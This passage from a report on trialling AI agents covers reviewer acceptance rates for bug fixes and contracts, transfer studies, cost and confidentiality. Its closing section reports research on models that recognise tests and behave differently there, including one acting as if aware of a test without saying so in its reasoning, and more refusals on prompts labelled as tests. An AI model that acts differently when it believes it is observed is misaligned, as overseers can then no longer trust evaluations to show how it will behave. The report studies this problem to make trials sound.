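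| Accepted fixes that caused one within eight weeks | 2 | 1 |

The 95% confidence interval for the agent's acceptance rate is about 66% to 76%, so the prediction of 80% was too high. The agent's rate is also 11 points below the developers' rate, with an interval of 4 to 18 points.

The agent's failure rate is too high for it to work alone. Without a reviewer, all eight of its serious faults would have reached customers. That is 2.7% of its tickets, with an interval of about 1.4% to 5.2%, so even the low end is above the manager's limit. The reviewer also stopped two of the three serious faults in the developers' fixes. The company requires review for its developers too, so letting the agent work without it would remove a safeguard that people still have.

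The agent may still be useful with a reviewer. Researchers can use the log of interventions and review time to tell whether the agent saves more work than it creates.

Some tickets may also be safe to hand over to the agent. Before the trial, the manager had put tickets that can't affect a charge in a separate group. The reviewer accepted 108 of the agent's 120 fixes for these tickets (90%), and none of the 120 would have caused a serious failure. The true rate of serious failures could still be as high as about 2.5%, so the manager has the reviewer check the fixes for the next 180 tickets of this kind. If those are free of serious failures too, the agent can handle this group alone, though the reviewer still checks a random fifth of its fixes. For all other tickets, the agent proposes a fix and a developer decides whether to use it.

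If the manager had chosen the low-risk group after seeing the results, the 120 tickets would be much weaker evidence, because in any set of 300 tickets someone can find a group in which nothing went wrong.

### Deciding about customer contracts

The bug trial doesn't show whether the agent can check the company's customer contracts, so the manager needs another trial. The company's lawyers review the agent's work, and the agent gets the templates, past negotiations and pricing rules that a new lawyer would see. The follow-up is harder because nobody may notice a bad clause until a customer disputes it years later. The manager could ask a second lawyer to check a sample of the approved contracts for serious mistakes, but some will still go unnoticed.

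The company handles 40 contracts a month, so two groups of 293 would take more than 14 months. The manager instead starts with a trial of 60 contracts for the agent and 60 for the lawyers, which takes three months and can detect a gap of about 22 points. Suppose the reviewers accept 51 of the lawyers' contracts (85%) and 24 of the agent's (40%). The gap is 45 points, with an interval of about 30 to 60. The manager doesn't need a larger trial to decide against using the agent for this work.

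A small trial can rule an agent out much more easily than it can show that the agent is safe. If the reviewers had accepted 51 of the agent's 60 contracts too, and found no serious mistakes in any of the 60, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 5%.

The result shows that an 80% coding score wasn't enough for these contracts, but coding skill may still have helped. An agent with a 40% coding score might have had only six contracts accepted. Finding out would require testing agents with different coding scores on the same contracts.

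### What would support or undermine each claim

A study of transfer therefore repeats the trial with many agents and compares their benchmark scores with the share of their work that reviewers accept. Reviewer acceptance is a better standard of comparison than another benchmark. Desai and colleagues point out that few benchmarks, if any, have gone through construct validation, so scores on two benchmarks may agree even if neither test is valid.

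| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding scores carry over to real coding work (near transfer) | On random tickets from many companies, agents with higher scores get more fixes accepted, at about the predicted rates | Well-equipped agents with high scores do no better than agents with low scores, or fall far short of the predicted rates |
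| Security scores carry over to real networks (near transfer) | In authorised tests of many defended networks, agents with higher scores find more serious flaws, with few false reports, and stay within the agreed targets | High scorers find no more real flaws than low scorers, or defenders stop them all equally early |
| Coding scores carry over to other fields (far transfer) | Coding scores predict acceptance of contracts and budgets, and extra training on code alone raises it | Agents improve at code while their work on contracts and budgets stays the same |
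| The agent has general competence | Reviewers in many occupations accept most of its work, including vague assignments, and serious failures are rare | The agent fails regularly in several ordinary kinds of work, even if its average is high |

The table specifies extra training on code alone because a correlation wouldn't show that coding skill causes success in other fields. The row on general competence uses acceptance rates instead of correlations because that claim is about how often the agent succeeds.

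These studies need to test many models. Wang and colleagues calculate that with about 20 models they could reliably detect only correlations of roughly 0.62 or stronger. They also repeatedly drew seven models at random from a set of 18 in which two safety scores were almost unrelated. In a quarter of the draws, the scores had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. By a standard approximation, detecting a true correlation of 0.3 would take about 85 models, more than most teams could test on live work.

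A study of transfer also needs many workplaces. Suppose researchers collect 30 tickets from each of ten companies, and 5% of the variation in success comes from differences between companies. The 300 tickets then provide about as much information as 122 tickets from 122 separate companies (300 / (1 + 29 × 0.05) ≈ 122).

### Cost, confidentiality and new models

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. In the post for METR, Righetti compares that cost with about $0.4 million for one leading biology benchmark and $2.9 million for another, and thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. Adding another model costs little once a trial has recruited its participants, so it makes sense to test several models together.

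The manager's trial should be much cheaper, because the company has to fix the tickets anyway. The main extra costs are preparing the trial, running the agent and redoing the 87 fixes the reviewer rejected. Some customers will also wait longer. Outside researchers also have to pay for expert time. One researcher Paskov and colleagues interviewed studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

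Confidentiality limits what others can learn from a trial. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that AI developers' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week for a task. A company could publish its procedure, its definition of a serious failure and the counts without revealing any tickets. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers' verdicts, unless an outside auditor checked a sample.

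Models can also go out of date before a study ends. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. Righetti suggests running detailed trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on every model. This approach works best when a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release.

A trial of an agent working alone is easier to repeat than one with human participants. The manager can save each ticket with the code as it was at the time, then give both to the next model. The saved tickets will lose value if the fixes get into a model's training data, and they can't show how a change would affect live customers. A new model should therefore start with full review of its work, even if it beats the old one on the saved tickets.

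### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in a test than at work if it can detect the test. METR's *Notes* describe a study from November 2026 in which AI agents investigated 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. The same clues could reveal that a billing system is simulated, although distinguishing two kinds of test is not quite the same as distinguishing a test from real work.

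Reading a model's reasoning won't always reveal that it has recognised a test. The forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Mythos has acted as if it knew it was in a test without any sign of this in its written reasoning. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace*, an independent project, compared prompts labelled as tests with prompts labelled as ordinary use. Six models refused the test prompts 7.5 to 13 percentage points more often. The two sets of prompts may also have differed in other ways, so recognition may not explain the whole gap.

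Much of this evidence concerns refusals and conduct, and less of it concerns whether models write better or worse code in a test. A trial will make an agent look less useful than it is if the agent refuses more in tests, and more dependable than it is if the agent takes more care in them.

Using the live queue removes many of the clues that the agent is being tested, because the tickets, customers and code are real. The agent should have the same account and instructions that it would have after the study, with no mention of a trial. Saved tickets are more likely to reveal the test, since the agent could notice their old dates.

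If the agent starts handling low-risk tickets alone after the trial, the manager can also use the random fifth that still goes to the reviewer to check whether its work is as good as before. With 160 such tickets a month, the reviewer would see about 32, and at the trial's 90% acceptance rate, about three would fail. If ten fail in one month, the manager should put the agent back under full review, then look for the cause, which might be a silent update, a new kind of ticket or a model that had behaved better during the trial.
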